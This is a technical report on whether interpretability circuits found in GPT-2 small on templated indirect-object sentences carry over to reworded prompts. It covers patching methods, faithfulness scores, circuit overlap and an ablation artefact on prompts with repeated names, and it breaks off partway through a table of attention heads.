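# Do circuits found on template sentences generalize to paraphrases and natural text?

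## What is a circuit, and why is it usually found on template sentences?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the computations inside trained neural networks and try to describe them in terms people can understand. Much of their work on language models is a search for circuits. A circuit is a small set of a model's parts, and the connections between them, that researchers claim produces the model's behaviour on one task, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that circuits in the earliest studies connected features, meaning human-interpretable properties of the input, while circuits in later studies connect parts of the network. This report uses the later sense.

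To find a circuit, researchers usually run the model on sentences that a short program generates from templates. A template is a fixed sentence frame with slots for names, places or numbers. People rarely write sentences like these, so it is an open question how far a circuit found on them explains the model's behavior on paraphrases or ordinary text.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

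The model keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and every layer adds to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets later layers read what earlier layers have added.

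Attention heads and MLP blocks both add vectors to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a query, compares it with a key from every position up to and including the current one, and converts the resulting scores into attention weights that sum to 1. It then uses these weights to average the value vectors from those positions, transforms the average, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. An earlier component can therefore influence a head by changing where it attends, through the queries and keys, or what it copies, through the values. An MLP block transforms the vector at each position without moving information between positions. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits for the next token.

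GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model used in much of the circuit literature, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP block, for a total of 144 heads. Researchers write "head 9.6" for head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. Each component's input is the sum of what all earlier components have added to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore treat every earlier component as connected to every later one by an edge, and change what passes along one edge while leaving the others alone. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

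### Activation patching on one prompt

Most of the later experiments start from a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject (S). S1 and S2 are the first and second occurrences of the subject's name, and END is the last token of the prompt, here "to".

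Activation patching finds the components that matter by replacing an internal activation with its value from another prompt and measuring how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs of the model. On the example they go like this:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt above and save the output of every head.
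2. Run it on a corrupted partner, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Only one token has changed, and the right answer is now "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one head with the value saved from the clean run, and let all later components recompute.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. If the patched head carries nothing that distinguishes the two prompts, the patched run gives about the same logit difference as the corrupted run. If the head carries something that matters, the logit difference moves back towards its clean value. Zhang and Nanda divide the amount recovered by the gap between the clean and corrupted values. For example, if the clean value were 3, the corrupted value −3 and the patched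 value 0, the effect would be 0.5. Repeating the patched run for each of the 144 heads shows which heads matter.

One can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that clean-into-corrupted patching tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while corrupted-into-clean patching tests whether it is necessary. If two heads do the same job and either one is enough, corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works, so a researcher who patches only from corrupted into clean will miss both.

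The choice of partner prompt matters at least as much. Patching can reveal only the components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so it misses those that handle what the prompts share, such as the grammar that calls for a name in the last slot. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an IOI prompt, and each traces different information. Replacing the names but keeping the structure shows where the model represents the names. Changing which of the two names is repeated, while keeping the opening the same, traces both the indirect object's identity and its position. Replacing the second occurrence of the repeated name with a third name shows which components depend on the repetition.

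Each patch costs a run of the model, and one run for each of 32,491 edges adds up quickly. Edge attribution patching (EAP), the method that Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) proposed in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates all the effects together. In the notation of Hanna and colleagues, the score of an edge from component u to component v is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and the corrupted prompt, L is a loss that rises as performance on the task falls, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of that loss with respect to the input of v. The score is a change multiplied by a slope. Two forward passes and one backward pass supply every term for every edge. The price is that the estimate extends a straight line from the clean prompt, and the model's true response curves. When Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching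 effects on a task of completing Python docstrings, the match was weak (R² = 0.27), although the highest-scoring edges still recovered circuits that people had found by hand better, over three tasks, than the earlier automatic methods did. A flat spot is worse than a curve: if the gradient happens to be near zero at the clean prompt, the edge scores near zero however much a full replacement would change the output. Hanna and colleagues deal with this in EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. They blend the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, compute the gradient at each blend, and use the average in place of the single slope. Five blends are enough in practice. With either method the researcher then builds the circuit from the highest-scoring edges.

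### The IOI circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for IOI. The model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject on 99.3% of 100,000 generated prompts, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. They traced the computation backwards from the logits with path patching, a finer form of activation patching that changes what one head sends to a chosen receiver and holds the other heads fixed. Patching whole heads would not have been enough. When Zhang and Nanda later did this one head at a time and scored the result by logit difference, only one of the three name-mover heads, which write the answer, passed their detection threshold.

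The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after S1 | S1 | information about the subject's name |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | the position of the earlier occurrence |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | the token after S1 | a pointer to S1, and a sign that the name is a repeat |
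| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | a change in the name movers' queries that lowers their attention to the subject |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | earlier names, chiefly IO | the name they attend to |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | earlier names | the same, with the sign reversed |
| Backup name-mover | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | END | varies | mostly names, once the name movers are out of action |

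In the example sentence, the previous-token heads record at "went" that the token before it was "John". At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and the induction heads attend to "went", which now carries that record. Both groups output the position of the first "John". At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and pass this information into the queries of the name-mover heads. The name movers then put most of their attention on "Mary" (0.59 on average across prompts) and copy that name to the output.

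What the S-inhibition heads send is a signal, in the sense of a small piece of content that determines where another head attends. Wang and colleagues separated it into two parts, one carrying the subject's name and the other the position of its first occurrence. They patched in the heads' outputs from prompts with random names, with the two names in swapped positions, and with both changes together. Swapping the positions alone took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99; random names alone lowered it only to 2.45. The whole set of results fits a simple sum,

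logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and the name variable is 0 for an unrelated name. The circuit thus depends more on where the subject stood than on who the subject was. The position in question seems to be relative. Outputs patched in from prompts with a longer opening, but the same distance between S1 and S2, left the logit difference where it was (3.57 against 3.56).

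Wang and colleagues summarise the circuit as a three-step algorithm: identify all the names in the sentence, remove every name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. These steps don't depend on the words around the names, so the algorithm should work on many sentences that no template generates. If a prompt repeats both names, however, the algorithm removes both and leaves nothing to output, a prediction that later work tested.

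The circuit doesn't fully explain the model's behavior even on the template sentences. Its 26 heads reach 87% of the full model's logit difference when the other heads are switched off. Knocking out all three name-mover heads lowers the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensate. The circuit contains no MLP blocks because Wang and colleagues left all of them running. Knocking out every MLP block after the first turned the logit difference negative (−1.1), so the heads do not perform the task alone.

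### Why researchers use templates

The prompts behind these results come from 15 templates. One is "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]", where B is the subject and A is the indirect object. In another, one person hands something to the other while they are commuting, and a third begins with the place they visited and the object that was there. The prompt stops just before the last name. Each template comes in two name orders. In the BABA order, shown above, the subject's name comes first, as in "John and Mary … John … Mary". In the ABBA order, the indirect object's name comes first, as in "Mary and John … John … Mary". With only one order, a model could succeed by always repeating the name in the same position.

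The fifteen templates vary little. Each introduces two names joined by "and", repeats the subject's name, and ends in "to". Thirteen use the verb "give", and the other two use "said to". None puts the indirect object in a separate sentence from the subject, refers to anyone by a pronoun, or mentions anyone besides the two named people.

The first practical use of this uniformity is to keep prompts aligned. Patching copies an activation from, say, position 10 of one prompt to position 10 of another, which makes sense only if both prompts have the same kind of word there. For this reason, Wang and colleagues used only single-token names, places and objects. If "Mary" were replaced by a two-token name, every later token would shift by one position, and the patch would insert one word's activation at its neighbour's position. EAP-IG also requires alignment because it blends two prompts token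 by token.

Templates also make it easy to pair each prompt with a counterfactual that differs in one name and has a known answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping the name in this way rather than adding random noise to the embedding of the key word, a method that needs no counterfactual. In their comparison, the noise appeared to disrupt the model's normal operation. With noise, head 0.10, which helps with the task, came out as harmful on some measures.

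Template sentences also make scoring simple. Circuit researchers want answers that fit in one token, so that they can check whether the model was right by comparing two logits at one position. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of when GPT-2 small fails at IOI, lists this among its reasons for choosing the task, along with the fact that the prompts vary along controlled dimensions. Templates also provide a practically unlimited supply of prompts. A list of 100 first names yields 9,900 ordered pairs for each template, and varying the places and objects multiplies that number. Tasks without such a generator have far fewer prompts. When Hanna and colleagues built a set of prompts about countries and their capitals, the number of countries limited them to 190.

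Circuits can be found without templates. For a task on subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are"), Hanna and colleagues took sentences of varied structure from an existing dataset and paired each with a copy in which the subject was switched between singular and plural. This worked because agreement depends on a single word with an obvious opposite. Few behaviours in ordinary text have a ready-made opposite of equal length.

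### How mean ablation ties the test to the template

Researchers test a proposed circuit by switching off the rest of the model and checking whether the behaviour survives. The crudest method, zero ablation, sets the output of every excluded component to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the average output they usually receive. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and turned to mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts.

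The ablation removes whatever varies across the prompts being averaged and keeps whatever they share. An average over IOI prompts would remove the particular names but keep the fact that one name occurs twice, which is half the solution. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". In these prompts no name repeats and there is no single right answer.

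They also computed a separate average for each template, because a given position holds different kinds of words in different templates. The third token is a name in "Then, Mary and John" and the word "and" in "When Mary and John", so an average across the two would mix a name with a conjunction. Separate averages preserve the grammar, as Wang and colleagues intended, but they also narrow what the score means. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, point out that mean ablation amounts to replacing a component with a constant. The 87% is therefore a score for the 26 heads together with a set of constants for the template at hand. Those constants can encode where the names stand and that the next word should be a name.

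If someone rewords the sentence, the old constants no longer fit its positions, so the researcher has to generate a new family of three-name prompts in the new wording before running the test. A newspaper sentence has no such family. The researcher could write variants by hand, or average over unrelated text and lose the grammar too, but either choice changes the procedure that gave 87%, and a lower score might reflect that change rather than a fault in the circuit. Patching from a corrupted partner is similarly restricted, because the partner differs from the original by only a word or two. Heimersheim and Nanda state more generally that patching results describe the model's behaviour only on the distribution of prompts used.

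### What can happen when the prompt changes

A language model often still solves a task when the prompt looks different. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) observe in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers typically study a circuit only in the prompt format where they found it, so there is no prior reason to expect it to carry over to other formats. They distinguish three things that could be happening inside the model when it still answers correctly.

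The same components may play the same roles whatever the sentence. The name movers would then still copy the name that the S-inhibition heads don't steer their attention away from, and the circuit would explain the model's performance on the task in general.

The same components may play different roles on different prompts. On repeated sequences of random tokens, induction heads raise the logit of the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, but in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit their output marks the subject's position. The same heads could therefore be important on two prompts even if the explanation of what they do is true for only one.

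Alternatively, different components may take over when the wording changes. GPT-2 small's backup name mover heads can take over from other heads, although they did so when those heads were removed, not when the wording changed. If new wording had the same effect, each prompt format might need its own circuit, and the circuit Wang and colleagues found would describe only how GPT-2 small completes sentences from their 15 templates.

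## How can a circuit be tested on prompts it was not found on?

A researcher who has found a circuit on one template can test it in three ways on differently worded prompts that the model still completes correctly. The first is to freeze the circuit, keeping the same components and edges, and measure its faithfulness on the new prompts. The second is to run the discovery method again on the new prompts and compare the resulting circuit with the original. The third is to check whether each component still does the job that the original explanation gave it. These tests measure different things, so a circuit can pass one and fail another.

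### Running the frozen circuit

In the frozen test, the model reads a new clean prompt, but every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted partner. Hanna and colleagues rescale the result so that tasks with different measures become comparable, and Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write the score as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

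Here m is the measure of performance, usually the logit difference, and G is the full model. C is the model with only the circuit's edges left clean. The empty circuit, ∅, has no clean edges, so it is equivalent to running the model on the corrupted prompt. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit.

Some studies use the simpler ratio m(C) / m(G), which can differ a good deal from f. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit is such a ratio. In an invented example, the full model has a logit difference of 3 on the new prompts and −3 on their corrupted partners, where the two names have swapped roles. If the circuit reaches 2.4, then f = (2.4 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.9, while the ratio is 2.4 / 3 = 0.8. A circuit with a logit difference of 0, which makes the two names equally likely, would get 0.5 on f and 0 on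 the ratio. The gap depends on m(∅), the score on the corrupted prompts. Hanna and colleagues corrupt IOI prompts by changing the second "John" to a third name, which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Then m(∅) is close to 0 and the two formulas nearly agree. A transfer score of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula and which corruption produced it.

The ablation method matters too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which zero ablation and resampling, which substitutes values from other prompts, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

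Researchers also differ in how strictly they freeze the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges that the discovery method selected, from source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected outgoing edge. If a head has a hundred outgoing edges and the circuit includes one of them, source-level evaluation keeps all hundred. In the paper's experiments, source-level evaluation raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. So a list of heads may transfer well partly because of edges that were not in the discovered circuit.

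A circuit rarely scores exactly 1 even on the prompts it was found on, so Rai and colleagues compare the frozen circuit with a circuit found on the new prompts. They test both on held-out new prompts and count a shortfall as a failure only if it exceeds the noise floor, which they estimate by resampling the test prompts with replacement (bootstrapping) and measuring how much the score changes. In a hypothetical case where the new circuit scores 0.75 and the frozen one scores 0.70, the shortfall of 0.05 would not count as a failure if the noise floor were 0.06.

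### Scores outside the range from 0 to 1

The score f can fall below 0 or above 1. In the example above, a circuit with a logit difference of 3.6 would score 1.1. This can happen when the circuit omits components that work against the correct answer, such as the IOI circuit's negative name-movers. A version without them could easily outperform the full model, but it would describe the model less well, since the aim is to match the model's behaviour rather than improve on it. A logit difference of −3.6 would score −0.1, which means that the circuit favours the wrong name even more strongly than the model does on the corrupted prompt. Errors on the two sides of 1 can also cancel when scores are averaged. Scores of 0.4 and 1.6 on two prompts average to 1, although the circuit matches the model on neither.

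Scores can be much more extreme when the full model barely shows the behaviour, because the denominator is then close to 0. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied this on individual sentences using unfaithfulness, defined as |1 − f|. In one set of subject–verb agreement sentences, most had low unfaithfulness in GPT-2 small, but one reached about 20. For that sentence, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, and adding more edges raised it to around 80. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each sentence, so averaging over unlike sentences could not have caused these scores.

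Unfaithfulness is the gap divided by the full model's shift, so it can be large even when the gap is small. Suppose that on one sentence, the full model's preference for the right verb shifts by 0.80 in probability between the corrupted and clean prompts, and the circuit's shifts by 0.60. The gap is 0.20 and the unfaithfulness is 0.25. If the full model's preference on another sentence shifts by only 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.11, the gap is 0.10, but the unfaithfulness is 10. In Wu and colleagues' data, the sentences with the weakest behaviour also tended to have the worst unfaithfulness and the smallest raw gaps.

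Division by a small number doesn't fully explain this. Wu and colleagues compared sentences where the behaviour was weak with sentences where it was strong. The most important edges contributed much more when the behaviour was strong, while the contributions of minor edges changed little. The minor edges, which the circuit leaves out, therefore make up a larger share of the total when the behaviour is weak. They conclude that unfaithfulness is useful for tracking one sentence's circuit as it grows, but not for judging which of two sentences has the better circuit.

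In transfer tests, a new wording often makes the task harder for the model, which shrinks the denominator. A bad score may then mean only that there was little behaviour to explain. Rai and colleagues test each model only on tasks that it performs with reasonable accuracy. Averaging the logit differences over all the prompts before dividing also helps, as does reporting the raw gap alongside f.

### Finding a new circuit and measuring the overlap

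Researchers usually compare an old circuit with a new one using Jaccard overlap (also called intersection over union), which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 50 have an overlap of only 50 / 150, or 0.33, even though half of each circuit's edges are also in the other. A value like 0.33 is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap expected by chance and the overlap between circuits found on the same kind of prompt.

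If two circuits each keep a random fraction p of the model's edges, a given edge is in both with probability p² and in at least one with probability 2p − p². The overlap expected by chance is therefore about p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p), which is 0.026 when each circuit keeps 5 percent of the edges. Rai and colleagues compared circuits of this size from different versions of the same task and found median overlaps between 0.45 and 0.55, about twenty times the chance level.

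Overlap above pure chance is weak evidence that two circuits match, however, because discovery methods don't select edges at random. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, used a stricter baseline. They trained transformers to choose the next step in short proofs written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. They then compared circuits from an ordinary model with those from a model trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. After grouping connections by layer and type, they measured the overlap between the ten highest-scoring groups in each circuit. The overlap was 0.163, well above what a uniform draw might suggest. But random draws that favoured high-scoring groups gave 0.155, so the scores alone would produce almost all of the overlap.

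The other reference point is a ceiling, the overlap between circuits found on different samples of prompts with the same wording. Discovery methods return somewhat different circuits for each sample, which limits how much overlap one can expect after a change of wording. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for EAP-IG and related methods on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Circuits from bootstrapped sets of prompts had a mean overlap of 0.561, while circuits from freshly generated sets averaged 0.790. A bootstrapped set repeats some prompts and omits about a third of the originals, so it contains less information than a fresh set of the same size. For new prompts in a new wording, the fair comparison is therefore new prompts in the old wording. Compared with 0.790, an overlap of 0.75 after rewording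 would be unremarkable, although on its own it might look as if a quarter of the circuit had changed.

The variation starts with individual edges. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact patching effects in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the variation often exceeded the mean. Discovery methods then apply a cut-off, so a tiny change in average score can move an edge near the threshold into or out of the circuit. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap under bootstrapping exceeds 0.8, and their own circuits average well below that.

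Some of this noise comes from the method. EAP-IG multiplies an average gradient by the edge's total change. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each blend of the two prompts by the change in that step, then add the products. On repeated samples of the same prompts, their version gave overlaps at least as high as EAP-IG's, with comparable unfaithfulness.

### Why low overlap need not mean a different mechanism

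A model may contain several small sets of edges that can each perform the task. If so, two runs of a discovery method can return different sets even if the model's processing has not changed. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for such sets deliberately. They searched for sheaves, circuits that can perform a task with every other edge set to zero. After finding one sheaf for IOI in GPT-2 small, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. Both sheaves ranked the right name above the other name on every test prompt. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, and they shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although random edge sets of these sizes would overlap by about 1.9%.

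The sheaves from 20 searches with the penalty averaged 99.6% accuracy, and of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one sheaf, only 11 appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that no single mechanism is responsible for the task. But 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly share no edges, and the 11 common edges scored over 90% by themselves. Removing either of the two sheaves described above also left the model near guessing, at about 46%, even though more than nine tenths of the other sheaf's edges remained, so the two can't be fully independent routes to the answer. Jaccard overlap counts every edge equally, so it can be tiny even when a few shared edges account for much of the accuracy.

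Accuracy is also a looser standard than faithfulness, since it requires only that the right name score higher than the wrong one. Chen and colleagues found a sheaf of three edges that meets this standard on 86.7% of prompts. The edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. In the circuit of Wang and colleagues, 10.7 is a negative name-mover, which lowers the logit of the names it attends to. One plausible explanation is that the head attends evenly to the whole sentence because its queries and keys receive no input. It would then lower the logit of "John", which appears twice, more than that of "Mary", which appears once. If so, the sheaf solves the task by a route that the intact model doesn't rely on.

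A stricter standard leaves fewer alternative circuits. Chen and colleagues repeated their comparison with Edge Pruning, a method that learns which edges to keep. The lowest overlap between IOI circuits from different runs was 0.064 when they trained it only to get the names right, and 0.340 when they trained it to match the model's probabilities over its whole vocabulary. Choices that ought not to matter also changed the circuits. ACDC, which removes edges one by one, returned different circuits when they changed the order in which it visited the heads within a layer, and EAP did so when they changed only the names in the prompts.

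Makou and colleagues came closer to testing transfer by checking whether circuits with different structures are interchangeable. They gave Pythia models sequences of five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again. The model had to produce the target, which only required copying. Each sequence used words of similar frequency in the training data, and they ran ACDC separately on each frequency band. The circuits differed in structure and were larger for rarer words. But edges found in only one band also improved performance in the others, and a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Activations taken from one band could also replace those from another.

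To check that their tests could detect a difference between circuits, Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two different rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other, it had to answer from a memorised list. Before any circuit discovery, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components in six of the models. On these models, the same procedure found that the circuits differed both in structure and in what they could do. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when the difference is this large. They could not detect differences between token positions or in what a component computes internally.

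The number of alternative circuits may depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons on ordinary-language questions and found that alternatives were common when the model was not confident in its answer and less common when it was. A rewording that makes the model less confident could therefore reduce the overlap between circuits without introducing a new mechanism.

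*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) measures structural overlap separately from cross-task faithfulness, because a circuit for one task may support a second task even if it shares few edges with the second task's circuit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat the problem as one of causal inference. Even on the prompts tested, the effect of ablating a circuit doesn't establish that the behaviour could be located only in that circuit, because a class of explanations may fit the same evidence.

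### Why shared components need not mean a shared mechanism

Two circuits with the same heads don't necessarily perform the same computation. For example, given four heads, A to D, in successive layers, one circuit might connect A to B and C to D, while another connects A to C and B to D. Their component overlap would be 1, but their edge overlap would be 0. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP's circuits could share most of their components with a circuit found by causal interventions and still be less faithful than EAP-IG's circuits.

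The measured overlap between circuits depends heavily on what is compared. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a circuit for each prompt in six tasks and measured how much of it belonged to the task's common circuit, defined as the units that appeared for at least half the prompts. The median was 88.6% when the units were heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. The models had between 234 and 1,188 components but well over 200,000 neurons, so two prompts can easily use the same MLP block while relying on different neurons within it. High component overlap also isn't specific to one task. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while circuits found for a single task by EAP-IG and another attribution method overlapped by only 0.23.

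Sheng and Fu warn that the overlap between lists of top heads can depend on how ties are broken. They ranked the heads in their Lean circuits by number of connections and compared the top ten from each model. The overlap was 0.666, about four times the figure for groups of connections. But many heads had equal counts, and the program had broken ties by head number. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, keeping the circuits and scores the same, the overlap fell to 0.028.

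The same edge can carry different information on different prompts. Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues, who found that the name-mover heads can keep their general role across IOI templates while the signals inside them are entirely different. Comparing heads or edges would not reveal this, so the researcher has to examine the signals themselves.

One can check each component's role by testing the original explanation of the IOI circuit on new prompts. At the last token, the name-movers should attend mostly to the indirect object and raise the logit of whatever name they attend to. Replacing the S-inhibition heads' output with its value from a prompt with the names swapped should redirect the name-movers towards the subject. This patching step is essential because attention patterns alone are only a correlation, in Joshi and colleagues' terms. A stronger test inserts a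 head's output from an old template at the matching place in a new prompt. If the later heads respond as they would to the new prompt's own value, the two signals are interchangeable for those heads.

High faithfulness can't replace this check. A frozen IOI circuit may produce correct answers on prompts where the algorithm it supposedly implements should fail, which Nainani and colleagues call S2 hacking. Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit found on a mixture of tasks can be faithful to all of them while combining separate mechanisms.

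### Reading the three tests together

The conclusions below assume that the model solves the new prompts, the newly found circuit is faithful on them, and the ablation suits the new wording. "High" overlap means close to the ceiling set by resampling.

| Frozen circuit on new prompts | Edge overlap with new circuit | Roles of components | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | High | Same | Good evidence for the same mechanism, at the level tested |
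| Faithful | High | Different | The same parts do different work, so the old explanation does not carry over |
| Faithful | Low | Same | Probably one mechanism with several possible circuits |
| Faithful | Low | Different | The old circuit can do the task, but the model may normally do it another way |
| Unfaithful | High | Same | A few missing edges probably matter |
| Unfaithful | Low | Different | Good evidence for a different mechanism |

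## Does the indirect-object circuit survive repeated names, reversed order and translation?

Wang and colleagues' proposed three-step algorithm removes every repeated name, so if a prompt repeats both names, GPT-2 small should have no basis for choosing between them. When researchers tested such prompts, the full model and the isolated circuit behaved quite differently.

### Repeating the indirect object

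Wang and colleagues themselves tested repeated names, as an attack on the model. Between the two clauses of an IOI prompt they inserted a short sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary was tired" or "Mary had a good day", so that both names occur twice before the blank. The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and GPT-2 small ranked the subject above the indirect object on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. The presence of an extra sentence doesn't explain the drop, because when the same sentences were about the subject ("John was tired"), the logit difference rose slightly, to 3.64, and the error rate fell to 0.4%.

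A second "Mary" makes GPT-2 small less accurate, as predicted, but the model was still right on more than three quarters of the prompts. A model that removed both names and then guessed would be right only about half the time, so something other than repetition must help GPT-2 small tell the names apart. Wang and colleagues noticed one change inside the model, which was that the S-inhibition heads, which normally attend to the second "John", also attended to the second "Mary". They found the circuit using prompts that never contain a second "Mary", and they left the circuit's own behaviour on prompts that do to later work.

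Nainani and colleagues tested the circuit on two prompt variants based on the 15 original templates. DoubleIO adds a clause about the indirect object, such as "Mary was happy", and TripleIO adds a second, such as "Mary sat on a bench". The final clause, in which John gives something to the person whose name is missing, is unchanged. They generated 200 prompts of each kind and compared the full model with the frozen IOI circuit, mean-ablating everything outside the circuit.

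| Measure | Base IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Frozen circuit's logit difference | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness (ratio) | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

The full model's preference for the right name, "Mary", weakens with each extra "Mary", but the circuit's does not. On TripleIO, the circuit's preference is more than two and a half times the model's. Nainani and colleagues had expected the circuit to answer "John" there because they thought it would suppress the most frequent name. The algorithm Wang and colleagues described doesn't count repetitions and would remove both names. The circuit instead kept answering "Mary" with near-perfect accuracy, contrary to both accounts.

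Nainani and colleagues also report that the full model chooses the right name on DoubleIO about 89% of the time. That figure is a logit difference of 2.118 converted to a probability between two names (1 / (1 + e^−2.118) ≈ 0.89), so it is not comparable with the share of prompts that Wang and colleagues counted. The logit differences are comparable, and they are surprisingly far apart, at 2.118 for DoubleIO and 1.23 for prompts in which Wang and colleagues repeated exactly the same names. Nainani and colleagues attach the extra clause with a comma, whereas Wang and colleagues made it a separate sentence, and the filler phrases differ too. The damage evidently depends on the wording around the second "Mary" as well as on the repetition.

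### How the ablation supplies the answer

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's advantage over the full model to the way one runs the circuit.

The IOI circuit consists of heads at particular positions. The duplicate-token and induction heads belong to it only at S2, the second "John", because on the original prompts no other name occurs twice and Wang and colleagues found no important effect elsewhere. To run the circuit, a researcher overwrites the output of these heads at every other position with its mean. On a DoubleIO prompt, the other positions include the second "Mary", and the consequences run as follows:

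1. In the full model, the duplicate-token heads respond both at the second "John" and at the second "Mary".
2. In the circuit, the mean ablation erases their response at the second "Mary", so that only "John" still counts as a repeated name.
3. The S-inhibition heads, at the end of the prompt, pick up the one repetition that is left and steer the name-movers away from "John".
4. The name-movers copy "Mary".

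The test was meant to show how the circuit chooses between two repeated names, but the ablation leaves it only the repeated subject to use. Since the subject is always the wrong answer, this always leads the circuit to the right one. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, though the name is a little misleading because GPT-2 small doesn't do this when it runs intact. The original prompts don't reveal the problem because they repeat only one name, which the circuit keeps.

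S2 hacking depends on a circuit that restricts components to particular token positions. In the circuits that Hanna and colleagues find with EAP-IG, every edge is active at every token. Such a circuit would keep the duplicate-token heads active at the second "Mary", and its performance would probably follow the full model's decline more closely.

### The heads one by one

To find where the effect arises, Nainani and colleagues measured how each head divides its attention between the two repeated names. An S-inhibition head helps by attending to the second "John", because the name-movers then avoid that name. The earlier heads help by attending to the first "John" rather than the first "Mary". The researchers divided the helpful attention by the unhelpful attention in both the full model and the circuit.

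| Class | Head | Name it favours in the full model | Name it favours in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10 | neither | neither |
| Duplicate-token | 3.0 | neither, roughly | John |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.9 | neither, roughly | John |
| Induction | 5.8 | Mary | Mary |
| Induction | 6.9 | John, strongly | John, strongly |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9 | John, strongly | John, more strongly still |
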